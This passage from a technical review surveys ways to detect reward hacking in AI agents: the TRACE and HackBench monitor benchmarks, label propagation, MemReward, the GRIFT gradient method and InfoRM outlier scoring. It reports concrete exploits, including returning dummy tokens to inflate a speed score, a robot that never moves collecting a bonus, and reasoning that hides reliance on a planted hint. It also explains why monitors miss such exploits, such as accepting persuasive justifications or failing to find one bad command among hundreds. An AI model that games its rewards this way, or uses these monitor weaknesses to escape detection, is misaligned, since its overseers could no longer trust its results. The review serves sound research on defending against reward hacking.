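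The engineers rejected more transcripts in subjective categories, such as deliberately inefficient code, and the researchers removed those with high disagreement. This would have raised the kappas if they were calculated afterwards. It also removed borderline cases, on which a monitor would probably have made more mistakes.

Deshpande and colleagues then tested whether monitors do better when they can compare transcripts. They took the idea from training algorithms that reward each response relative to a group. They gave each monitor 1, 5 or 10 transcripts at a time and asked it to identify the exploitative ones. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had what the researchers call a detection rate of 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups.

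The TRACE paper describes the higher figure as detecting 63% of the exploits, but that figure is a macro F1, the average of one F1 score for finding exploitative transcripts and another for finding honest ones. On TRACE's mix of 268 exploitative and 249 honest transcripts, a monitor that never raised a false alarm would score 63% after catching only 35% of the exploits. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2's score of 45% on single transcripts would be worse than chance on this mix. A monitor can score that low by labeling nearly every transcript honest.

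For example, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the exploits, even though it had written them. When it reviewed transcripts in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points, the largest gain of any model. A group gives the monitor examples of ordinary work, which help it judge how much corner-cutting is normal. Monitors became better at identifying the type of exploit as the share of honest transcripts in a group rose from 25% to 90%, which is encouraging because most real collections are mostly honest.

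Part of the gain may come from the prompt, though. The published prompt describes the task as analysing "multiple agent trajectories to detect reward hacking outliers". That makes sense for a group but is confusing for a single transcript, which has nothing to be compared with. The word "outliers" also suggests that at least one transcript in the group is exploitative, which may lead the monitor to flag more of them. A test with a separate prompt for single transcripts would show how much of the improvement comes from comparison.

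The researchers also read 34 transcripts for each model to see why monitors failed. Some monitors did not flag an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, and others because the agent had disclosed that it took a shortcut. Saxena describes a similar weakness in a LessWrong post about Hodoscope, a tool that helps people supervise agents. Monitors often accepted sophisticated justifications from reward-hacking agents, possibly because developers train agents and monitors in similar ways.

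Using several monitors may not help much if they share this weakness. The three best monitors on TRACE gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. Even the best one made many mistakes, so the other two must have made most of the same mistakes, and a vote among the three would correct few of them.

### HackBench: finding one command among hundreds

Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started from real runs in which agents worked on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The agents seldom cheated when the instructions prohibited it, and their exploits were of only a few types, so the researchers had a language model, GLM-5.2, add exploits to real transcripts. The model inserted commands that carried out a chosen exploit, then edited later outputs to match. For example, if an inserted command changed a reported score, every later mention of that score had to change. This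 produced 128 transcripts in which the researchers know exactly which commands were added. They found another 41 with natural exploits.

Some of the exploits are hard to recognise without understanding the task. One task is to serve a language model to many users as quickly as possible, and the scorer measures speed but not the quality of the text. One agent returned dummy tokens during the speed test and raised its throughput from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. In another task, an agent trains a simulated one-legged robot to hop. The score includes a bonus for staying upright, so a robot that never moves can collect about 1,000 points per episode. Each command in such a run looks like ordinary training, so only someone who knows what the score rewards would notice the problem.

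The HackBench transcripts are also very long. A typical one contains 264 commands, and the median number of exploitative commands is 1. A typical transcript also has more than a million characters, or about 265,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. That exceeds the 200,000-token limit that kept the TRACE groups to ten transcripts, so several of the models in the TRACE experiments could not have read even one typical HackBench transcript in full, let alone compared it with others.

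The monitor reads a full transcript with numbered commands and lists the numbers of those it classifies as exploitative. The researchers calculate precision and recall over the commands in each transcript and average both over all 169 transcripts.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
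| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

The average F1 is lower than both the average precision and the average recall because the monitors' precision and recall were uneven across transcripts. Suppose a monitor has perfect precision and 20% recall on one transcript, and 20% precision and perfect recall on another. Its average precision and recall are both 60%, but its F1 is only 33% on each transcript. A reviewer relying on it would miss most of the exploitative commands in the first transcript, and most of the commands flagged in the second would be innocent.

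Locating an exploit is more useful to a reviewer than scoring the whole transcript, because an expert can go straight to the suspicious commands instead of reading a million characters. Locating it is also harder, since a monitor might correctly flag a run as suspicious but identify the wrong command. An F1 of 65% is therefore compatible with the high AUROC on MALT.

HackBench cannot measure how often monitors would flag an honest run, because every transcript in it contains an exploit. The prompt tells the monitor to return an empty list if the run is legitimate, but on this benchmark that answer is always wrong. Even the best monitor was wrong about 30% of the commands it listed, averaged over transcripts. This suggests that false alarms would be common on honest runs, but measuring their rate would require testing on such runs.

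### Natural and synthetic exploits

Researchers know where synthetic exploits are without having to search for them. Synthetic exploits can also cover types that agents seldom produce today but might produce later. METR tried an alternative, telling models to reward hack, and reports that it did not work very well. It had more success telling them to underperform deliberately, but many of those agents mentioned the instruction. METR had another model remove such remarks from the transcripts, but still considers the prompted examples often too obvious.

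Inserting an exploit into a real run keeps more real evidence than inventing the whole run. In HackBench, the inserted commands appear among hundreds of real ones, while in TRACE the model also wrote the honest work around the exploit. However, if the edited outputs differ slightly in style from the real ones, a detector trained on them may learn to recognize the editing. Researchers could test for this by inserting harmless commands in the same way and checking whether the detector flags them.

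Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also checked whether each insertion was valid, and people annotated the cases on which the two models disagreed. A mistake that both models made could enter the answer key without a person noticing. Both models were then tested as monitors, along with GLM-5.2, which had written the insertions. None of the three did especially well, so helping to make the test probably didn't give them much of an advantage. But if the answer key was wrong about a case, any monitor that judged it correctly would still be marked wrong.

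The headline scores on HackBench combine natural and inserted exploits, and about three-quarters of the transcripts contain inserted ones. A monitor could therefore score well overall while missing many natural exploits. Separate scores would be useful, given the earlier failure of a probe that had worked almost perfectly on planted flaws in code. However, the score for natural exploits would be imprecise because there are only 41 cases.

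### What a model-based screen leaves out

Natural exploits avoid these problems, but researchers have to find them first. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen each transcript in eight chunks, and human auditors then reviewed the transcripts it flagged. They chose this screening set-up because it had the highest recall in a pilot study. The audit can remove honest transcripts that the model flagged by mistake, but it cannot recover exploits that the model missed, because nobody reviews those transcripts.

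Testing a monitor only on exploits that a screening model found makes the monitor look better than it is if the two models have similar weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection contains 100 exploitative transcripts and the screening model finds 70. A monitor that catches 63 of those 70 has a measured true positive rate of 90%, but if it catches only 9 of the 30 that the screening model missed, its rate on the whole collection is (63 + 9) / 100, or 72%. A monitor identical to the screening model would score 100% on the test, however many exploits it missed in the collection.

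GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the monitors tested on HackBench, and it had the second-highest recall. The screen may have raised its recall, but only 41 of the 169 transcripts came through the screen, and finding the exact command is a different task from flagging a chunk. A monitor from another developer would not fully avoid the bias either, because the monitors on TRACE often agreed with each other.

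A screen probably misses some kinds of exploit more often than others. Evidence from TRACE and Hodoscope suggests that it tends to miss exploits that an agent explained persuasively or that the user approved. It may also miss those that take specialist knowledge to spot, such as the motionless robot. A human reviewer would add the most to the model's judgment in these cases, but the screen keeps the reviewer from seeing them.

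A screen may miss very few obvious exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents easy opportunities to hardcode answers or edit test files, and checked a model judge against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. These results support using a model to find plain cases of test tampering, but they are less reassuring about long research runs. Quan and colleagues found that the four strongest judges in their wider benchmark were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on their other open-ended sources.

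Screening also affects which honest transcripts end up in a test. A transcript that a model flags and a human auditor clears is an honest run that looks like cheating. Such transcripts would be ideal for measuring false alarms, but HackBench excludes all honest runs, including these. METR's 1,014 reviewed honest transcripts are more useful for this purpose, though nearly all came from two models.

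METR's use of several search methods reduces dependence on any one model. An abnormal score can expose an exploit that a monitor would have judged acceptable, as when METR's staff found obvious cases that their monitors had missed. Researchers would also need to review a random sample of the transcripts that no method flagged, both to estimate how many exploits all the methods miss and to correct a count of flagged transcripts for the monitor's misses.

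Such a sample would have to be fairly large. If 2.6% of the unflagged transcripts were exploitative, the same rate as in METR's reviewed Claude runs, reviewing 400 of them would uncover about 10 exploits. That would be enough to show that the search had missed a substantial number, but too few to measure precisely how well a monitor catches them.

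## Spreading labels to similar outputs: MemReward and gradient fingerprints

Label propagation applies experts' audit labels to similar outputs that no one has reviewed. A prompted monitor instead reads every transcript, and the labels only show how often it is wrong. If an expert has marked one response as exploitative and a thousand unreviewed responses closely resemble it, label propagation marks those as exploitative too. Comparing texts usually takes little compute, so a few hundred reviews might cover a whole training run. The method depends on whether outputs it measures as similar deserve the same label.

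### How label propagation works

Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed label propagation in 2002 for problems where labels are scarce and unlabelled examples are plentiful. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, sets out the algorithm, which would work as follows on audit labels:

1. Turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
2. Link the outputs, giving closer pairs a heavier link. Zhu uses the weight exp(−d²/α²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and α controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
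3. Give each reviewed output the value 1 if it is exploitative and 0 if it is honest. Unreviewed outputs can start at any value.
4. Replace each output's value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values, then reset the reviewed outputs to the experts' labels.
5. Repeat step 4 until the values stop changing.

Suppose four outputs form a chain with equal links. An expert has labelled the first one exploitative and the last one honest, and nobody has reviewed the two in between, u and v. If both start at 0.5, the values change like this:

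| Round | Exploit (reviewed) | u | v | Honest (reviewed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0 |
| Settled | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Under the averaging rule, u must equal (1 + v)/2 and v must equal (u + 0)/2, so the final values are u = 2/3 and v = 1/3. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, interpret such a value as a probability. Someone who starts at u and keeps stepping to a random neighbour has a 2/3 chance of reaching the exploit before the honest output. With a threshold of 1/2, the method flags u and passes v.

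Suppose that v is an exploit in an honest style, such as a wrong solution laid out exactly like a correct one. Its embedding is still closest to the honest output, so its links and final value are the same as before, and the method misses it. More rounds of averaging don't help. Reviewing v would catch the exploit and also raise u from 2/3 to 1, since both of u's neighbours would then be exploits. Zhu's thesis combines label propagation with active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the next example for the expert to label. It might choose v, because a value of 1/3 is fairly uncertain. But an exploit surrounded by honest outputs would have a value near 0, so the algorithm would be unlikely to choose it.

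Such methods assume that points are likely to have the same label if they are close together, or if they lie in the same cluster or along the same curve (Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, 2003, *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*). The paper illustrates the second part of this assumption with two interlocking crescents of points, with one labeled point in each. Copying the nearest label gets parts of both crescents wrong, because the tip of one lies close to the middle of the other. Label propagation gets them right by following each crescent from point to point. This could help if an exploit changes gradually during training, since the intermediate versions would link the latest version to one that an expert reviewed early on.

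Rare exploits cause another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues warn that on real data the 1/2 threshold tends to put far too many examples on one side, because the graph often reflects something other than the distinction of interest. Their correction rescales the values to match a known proportion q of positive examples. In the chain, it would flag u only if q is above 1/3, and v only if q is above 2/3. The correction changes how many outputs the method flags, but it never flags v without also flagging u. It also requires an estimate of prevalence, which labels like METR's cannot provide. Even random labels may be too few to estimate it well. Zhou and colleagues found that the corrected method got worse on a four-topic text task when the number of labelled documents rose from 4 to 10. The first four, one per topic, happened to match the true proportions well, but the first ten did not.

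Step 4 also assumes that the experts are right. If a persuasive wrong answer fools a reviewer, as often happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the method permanently uses that answer as a source of "honest" labels for everything nearby. In Zhou and colleagues' version, an output takes most of its value in each round from its neighbours and only a small share from its original label (1% in their experiments), so enough neighbours can override a mistaken label. They can also override a correct one, so this version may discard an expert's label on an exploit that closely resembles the honest outputs around it.

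### MemReward: predicting missing rewards

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning, for cases where a developer can check the answers to only 20% of the training questions. It uses the responses that the developer can check to predict rewards for the other 80%, so the developer doesn't have to drop those questions.

MemReward builds a graph from questions, the model's reasoning and its final answers. Each question links to the seven labelled questions with the most similar embeddings, and to the model's attempts at it. A graph neural network passes information along these links. Unlike label propagation, which averages labels with fixed weights, the network combines vectors describing each item, using weights learned from the labelled responses. After two rounds of passing information, it predicts the probability that a response is correct. A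 response to an unlabelled question earns a reward of 1 if that probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

One question asked how many days 12 pints of juice would last someone who drinks three cups a day. The model had answered each of the seven neighbouring questions correctly between zero and five times out of eight, which gives little indication of whether a particular response to the new question is right. But the network can also use each response's reasoning and answer. It scored the five correct responses between 0.58 and 0.77 and the three wrong ones below 0.05.

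Luo and colleagues trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and averaged each model's scores over ten benchmarks in maths, question answering and programming.

| Rewards for the other 80% of questions | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (questions dropped) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Vote of the nearest labelled questions | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Label propagation | Not tested | 76.0 |
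| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True rewards | 70.5 | 79.1 |

MemReward reports reaching 97.3% of the fully supervised score on the larger model, but training on the labelled 20% alone reaches 95.6%. MemReward closes 39% of the remaining gap to full supervision on the larger model and 69% on the smaller one. Plain label propagation closes only 9%, a gain of 0.3 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs.

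The simpler methods may have done poorly because they compare only questions. A nearest-neighbor vote based on question similarity should give all eight responses to a question the same reward. The training algorithm scores each response relative to the others for the same question, so it learns nothing when all eight rewards are identical. Label propagation used the same question similarities and probably had the same problem. An exploitation detector built this way might identify tasks where cheating is likely, but it could not identify which responses to a task involved cheating.

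A further experiment casts doubt on how much of MemReward's gain comes from its predictions. Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a fixed probability and left the true rewards unchanged. When that probability was one half, the predicted rewards carried no information, yet the smaller model still scored 67.1, 4.4 points above training on the labelled questions alone. That is about four-fifths of the original gain, and it may have come from practice on five times as many questions. Luo and colleagues attribute the robustness to the true rewards and to the comparison within groups. That could explain why the noise did little harm, but not why training on the extra questions with random rewards beat training without them.

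The network's accuracy is better evidence that it learned something useful. It correctly judged 83.8% of responses to new questions, compared with 77.5% for the nearest-question vote. The method also worked on new subjects, as a network trained only on question-answering data predicted correctness on maths with 84% accuracy, while a simpler network without the graph reached 71%. Code was harder, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.83 on the two programming benchmarks, compared with about 0.94 on the maths ones.

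MemReward spreads labels of correctness, not exploitation. On most of its benchmarks, a response is labeled 1 if it matches the reference answer or passes the tests, whether the model derived the answer soundly, guessed it or copied it from a leak. Luo and colleagues also tried rewards from a language-model judge, and the model's accuracy, as graded by the same judge, rose from 36.7% to 39.6%. If a judge like this accepted an exploit, MemReward would learn to reward similar exploits on questions the judge had never graded.

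The network is a reward proxy, since the policy trains on its predictions. Luo and colleagues kept the network fixed during training, and its accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 77.3% over 410 steps, so the policy did not obviously learn to exploit its errors. They tested random errors and left systematic bias and exploitation by the policy to future work.

### Gradient fingerprints: similarity inside the model

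Text embeddings compare the wording and subject of outputs, which an exploit can share with honest work. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses by their effect on the model that wrote them. In one of its examples, a maths problem includes the correct answer, 6, disguised as a hint. The model, which answers 5 without the hint, writes plausible reasoning that arrives at 6 and never mentions the hint.

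Their method, GRIFT, relies on gradients. For a prompt x and a response y, it first measures how surprising the response is to the model:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

The gradient of L indicates how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make the response more likely. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is that using a shortcut and solving the problem involve different computations, which leave different patterns in the gradient even when the texts look alike. They calculate a fingerprint in three steps:

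1. Select the five layers at which the model's internal representation of the text changes most.
2. Attach a small set of extra parameters, called LoRA adapters, to those layers and calculate the gradient for these parameters only.
3. Compress the result to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix, and scale it so that only its direction matters.

The calculation requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors of a commercial model rarely have. It is also slow. Wang and colleagues report that it takes 2.82 minutes per response, so processing 75,000 responses one after another would take about 147 days.

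The k-means clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert labels the 16 responses closest to each group's centre. The group with more honest examples becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the exploitative one. Each response's score is σ(d₊ − d₋), where d₊ and d₋ are its squared distances from the honest and exploitative centres and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. A response closer to the exploitative centre scores above 0.5.

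The 32 labels only determine which cluster gets which name. Because the border between the clusters depends only on the fingerprints, an expert who found an exploit in the honest cluster could not move that border. The "expert" in these experiments was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, given the same prompt as one of the monitors that GRIFT was meant to beat.

### What the fingerprints detected

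Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. In the maths and programming tasks, they planted hints that revealed the answer, then checked each correct response by replacing the hint with a wrong one. They labelled the original response honest if the model still got the right answer, and exploitative if it didn't. This test shows whether the model depended on the hint, which might not be clear from reading the response.

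The third task used multiple-choice logic questions from law-school admission tests, where a model can earn the reward by guessing. GPT-5 read the reasoning behind correct answers and labelled it exploitative if it was unsound. This definition of exploitation is broad, since it includes sincere but mistaken reasoning that reaches the right answer.

The comparison also included a prompted monitor and TRACE, a detector unrelated to the dataset of the same name. TRACE cuts off the reasoning at different points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model earns the reward after very little reasoning, it probably used a shortcut.

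| Task | GRIFT (F1) | Cutting off the reasoning (F1) | Prompted monitor (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Programming | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Maths, early in training | 67% to 77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

The monitors were versions of Qwen2.5 with 72 or 32 billion parameters, much weaker than the GPT-5 monitor that METR used. Wang and colleagues describe them as representative of text-based monitoring, not as the strongest monitors possible. A fairer comparison would have used GPT-5.3 as the monitor, since GRIFT's labels were produced with its help, but running it on every response would have cost far more.

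The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because exploitation was so common, reaching 78% of responses on the logic task and 81% on the programming task. At those rates, a detector that flagged every response would have F1 scores of about 88% and 90%, respectively, if "exploitative" is the positive class. Both are higher than GRIFT's. Wang and colleagues do not specify which class is positive. Flagging everything would score lower earlier in training, when exploitation was less common, but reporting AUROC would have avoided the problem.

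More convincing evidence comes from using GRIFT to choose training data. Wang and colleagues stopped training before exploitation became dominant, collected responses with correct final answers, and fine-tuned the model on those that a detector passed. They then measured how often the model answered correctly without relying on a hint.

| Fine-tuning data | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 30.5% | 19.6% |
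| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Selected by cutting off the reasoning | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

In programming, only GRIFT's selection improved the model. A model trained from the start without hints did much better (48.4% in maths and 36.5% in programming), so filtering recovered only part of the performance lost to the hints. But this measure does not depend on which class counts as positive, and GRIFT did best on both tasks. It also did best on the logic questions, raising test accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%, while random selection reached 48.3%.

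### Do similar outputs deserve the same label?

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of similarity on their maths task. They clustered the same responses by gradient, by the model's internal activations and by text embedding, and named the clusters the same way each time.

| Training step | Gradients (F1) | Internal activations (F1) | Text embeddings (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
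| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Text embeddings, the usual basis for label propagation, consistently performed worst. Response length does not explain the advantage of gradients, since exploitative and honest responses had similar numbers of characters, words and sentences.

All three methods collapsed at step 20, when more than 90% of responses were exploitative. Wang and colleagues explain that k-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits a lopsided collection in the wrong place. They consider this a minor problem because they want to catch exploitation early. But most audits have the opposite imbalance, with nearly all responses honest, and the experiments did not test this case. K-means would then probably split the honest responses by some irrelevant difference, such as subject, and all 32 reviewed examples might be honest.

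Even the useful clusters mixed honest and exploitative responses. In programming, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the examples from the honest cluster to be honest, but by the test with wrong hints, only 55% to 59% of the cluster was honest. GPT-5.3 read only the 16 most central responses, so either it misjudged many of them or the centre of the cluster was much more honest than the rest. Either way, labels from the centre misrepresented the whole cluster. The exploitative cluster was more reliable, with about 90% of its responses failing the test. An auditor could therefore put some trust in GRIFT's flags on this task but very little in its passes.

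MemReward, by Luo and colleagues, measures similarity differently and reports that a question's seven nearest neighbours share its reward label about 80% of the time. Like agreement between reviewers, that figure needs to be compared with chance. The network's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 24% of responses were in one class and 76% in the other, so two random responses would agree about 63% of the time. The neighbours' agreement is therefore about 17 percentage points above chance.

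The baseline matters even more for exploitation because exploits are rare. If 2.6% of outputs are exploitative, as in METR's reviewed Claude runs, two random outputs share a label about 95% of the time, so 95% agreement between neighbours would be no better than chance. The useful figure is the share of an exploit's neighbours that are also exploits, which would be 2.6% by chance.

Comparing texts cannot give some pairs of outputs the right labels. The agent that cheated at the word-guessing game could have made the same guesses as an honest player, and the two sets of guesses would have identical embeddings. Embedding whole transcripts may not help much, because one command among hundreds may barely change the embedding.

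Exploits of the same kind can also look nothing alike. The dummy tokens and the motionless robot in HackBench both exploit a badly designed score, but the two runs would share almost no words or commands. A label on the first would have little effect on the second, which would get its label from ordinary robot-training runs. Measuring how far a run is from everything already reviewed might reveal such an exploit, if it is unusual as well as new.

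A limited search found no study that spreads human experts' exploitation labels over a similarity graph. GRIFT comes closest, but it uses a language model instead of human experts and clusters instead of a graph. Quan and colleagues combined 92,761 examples from eleven datasets and kept their existing labels, while Jiang and colleagues used a judge to categorise exploits in programs.

Jiang and colleagues' collection of 173,561 labelled attempts at programming problems would suit a first test of label spreading. No problem appears in both its training and test portions. Researchers could hide all but a few hundred of the labels, spread the remaining labels to similar attempts, and count how many of the hidden exploits they recover at a fixed false positive rate. They could then repeat the test, hiding every label for one category of exploit, to see whether reviews of familiar exploits help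 find an unfamiliar one.

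## Scoring outputs by how unusual they are: InfoRM and Adversarial Reward Auditing

Label propagation cannot find an exploit that is unlike anything an expert has reviewed. Anomaly scoring might, because it needs no example of the exploit. It scores each new output by its distance from a reference set of outputs presumed to be normal. METR did something similar when it searched for abnormally high task scores, but such a search can miss an exploit that earns a believable score. Later methods compare outputs in more detail, using a system's actions or the internal activations of a reward model.

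### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this on policies that control simulated systems. In one simulation, the policy drives a car that has to join a busy motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car before it merged, which raised the average because the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed, but the stopped car made no progress. The switch came suddenly as the policies grew, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

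Pan and colleagues therefore tried to recognise a bad policy without measuring the true reward. They gave the detector a trusted policy, which people had verified as acceptable but not the best possible. The detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to each action. A large gap means that the trusted policy would probably have acted differently. They measured the gap with two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and summarised each run by the mean gap or by its range.

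| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon (AUROC) | Mean Hellinger (AUROC) | Range of Hellinger (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
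| Epidemic response, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector was close to chance on at least one task. In the epidemic task, the mean gaps detected the bad policies poorly while the range did well, perhaps because those policies differed sharply from the trusted one at a few moments and very little otherwise. An auditor would have to know which summary statistic to use before seeing the exploit.

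The samples are also very small. The first task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, so its AUROC is based on 21 pairs, and reversing one pair would change it by about 5 points. The best F1 on that task, 0.82, is what a detector would get by flagging every policy. One of the researchers assigned the labels by comparing the policies' true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out the policies they found ambiguous.

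These detectors evaluate whole policies, whereas an audit label applies to one output. Their comparison also works poorly for text. Two equally good answers can share few words, so a detector that compared word probabilities would flag many harmless changes of phrasing. InfoRM avoids this by comparing a reward model's internal representations of responses, which should ideally omit differences that people don't care about.

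### The information bottleneck

An ordinary reward model converts a response into thousands of internal numbers and then into one score. The internal numbers record a lot that has little to do with quality. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, forced the response through an information bottleneck, a much shorter list of numbers that the score must be calculated from. Training maximises

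I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is a pair of responses, Y is the human ranking of the pair, and S is the compressed representation. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is high if S predicts which response people preferred. The second is high if S contains details of the responses that the ranking does not account for, and β sets how heavily training penalises those details.

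The researchers approximate these terms because they can't be calculated directly for long texts. For each response, the network produces a bell curve for every number in S and draws a random value from it. Training rewards the network for ranking pairs correctly under the Bradley–Terry model and penalizes it when the curves differ from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Encoding a detail increases this penalty, so it improves the overall training score only if the detail helps predict the ranking.

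The bottleneck removes information that is irrelevant to the recorded preferences, but those preferences don't always reflect quality. If annotators were biased towards long answers, training encourages the network to keep information about length. InfoRM still reduced this bias somewhat, as policies trained with it wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model.

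In one simulation from the 2024 experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the human annotators, so the researchers could measure the "true" reward throughout. With a standard reward model as the proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the true reward eventually fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even after the researchers deliberately reversed 25% of the preference labels. Miao and colleagues also noticed that policies that over-optimised the proxy produced many outliers in the compressed space, and they proposed a Cluster Separation Index to measure how far a policy's responses had drifted in that space.

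### Measuring the distance

The successor paper, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces that index with a score for each response. Its reference set contains responses from the model just before reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The method calculates the average μ of their compressed representations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response s is then

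D(s) = √[ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ]

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance rescaled by how much the reference responses vary in each direction. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance. The first is 2/2 = 1 standard deviation away and the second is 2/0.5 = 4 standard deviations away, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. Responses like the first are common in the reference set, while responses like the second are extremely rare.

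To decide which responses are unusual enough to flag, Miao and colleagues assume that the reference representations follow a multivariate bell curve. Under that assumption, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on how many numbers the representation contains. This distribution gives each response a p-value, the chance that an ordinary response would lie at least as far out. In the two-number example, the p-values are about 0.61 for (2, 0) and 0.0003 for (0, 2). The method flags responses with a p-value below 0.01, and the share of responses it flags is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

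Real representations had 128 or 256 numbers. With 128 numbers, the squared distance of an ordinary response averages 128, and the cut-off is about 168. If the assumptions held exactly, 1% of ordinary responses would exceed the cut-off, so a MOP of 1% would not indicate exploitation.

The assumptions do not hold exactly. The researchers keep only the reference responses within a high-probability region, so that the set looks more like a bell curve. Removing the extremes also reduces the estimated variation, so every new response looks more unusual. They also apply a transformation that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. With both adjustments, the 0.01 threshold does not necessarily produce a 1% false positive rate.

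### Results on chat responses

Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and examined their responses on 15 datasets, covering general instructions, factual questions and potentially harmful requests. Hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses from the same trained model. They compared this measure with two others on one model and one dataset. The two groups overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary distance, and nearly all cosine distances were close to zero. Outliers in the activations of a standard reward model, which has no bottleneck, did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

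During training against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training when it rose produced models that GPT-4 judged better than those from letting training continue or adding the usual KL penalty. Using MOP this way only requires it to show when a run is going wrong, which is easier than identifying individual bad outputs.

The results are weaker evidence about individual outputs, because GPT-4 rather than people labelled the responses as hacked or normal. Its prompt listed three faults: severe repetition, needless refusal, and wandering off the question. GPT-4 was given the query and the response but not the reward, so its labels do not show that a fault raised the score. Miao and colleagues cite their earlier work as evidence that GPT-4 agrees with human judgement. Even if that agreement is good, the labels cover only faults that a reader can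 see at once. A fluent wrong answer like those that fooled Wen and colleagues' reviewers meets none of the three criteria, so GPT-4 would presumably have labelled it normal.

The evidence for individual responses also consists mainly of plots. The separation looks convincing, but an auditor needs to know how many honest responses lie beyond a given threshold, which is hard to read from a plot of two distributions when honest responses greatly outnumber the others. An AUROC or a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, calculated against human labels, would be more useful.

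### From unusual to exploitative

A large Mahalanobis distance shows that a response differs from what the model wrote before reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning is meant to change what the model writes. In the two-number example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) have the same score of 4, and one could be an exploit while the other is a better answer than any in the reference set.

In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, for example, agents playing the Atari game Riverraid were rewarded for keeping a plane alive as long as possible with as little shooting as possible. The game's own score served as the true reward. Larger agents flew more skilfully and earned more of both rewards. Some agents instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game went on. Compared with a mediocre trusted pilot, the skilful agents and the frozen planes would both look unusual.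 Pan and colleagues did not run their detectors on this game, so it is unknown how the scores would have compared.

InfoRM's results are somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that a chat response can improve without moving far in the compressed space. The trained models' normal responses stayed close to the reference set, even though GPT-4 often preferred the trained models to the originals. But these were modest improvements in tone and helpfulness, and the reward model was trained on the same sort of responses. An agent that discovers a faster algorithm makes a much bigger change, and might well look as unusual as one that tampers with the timer.

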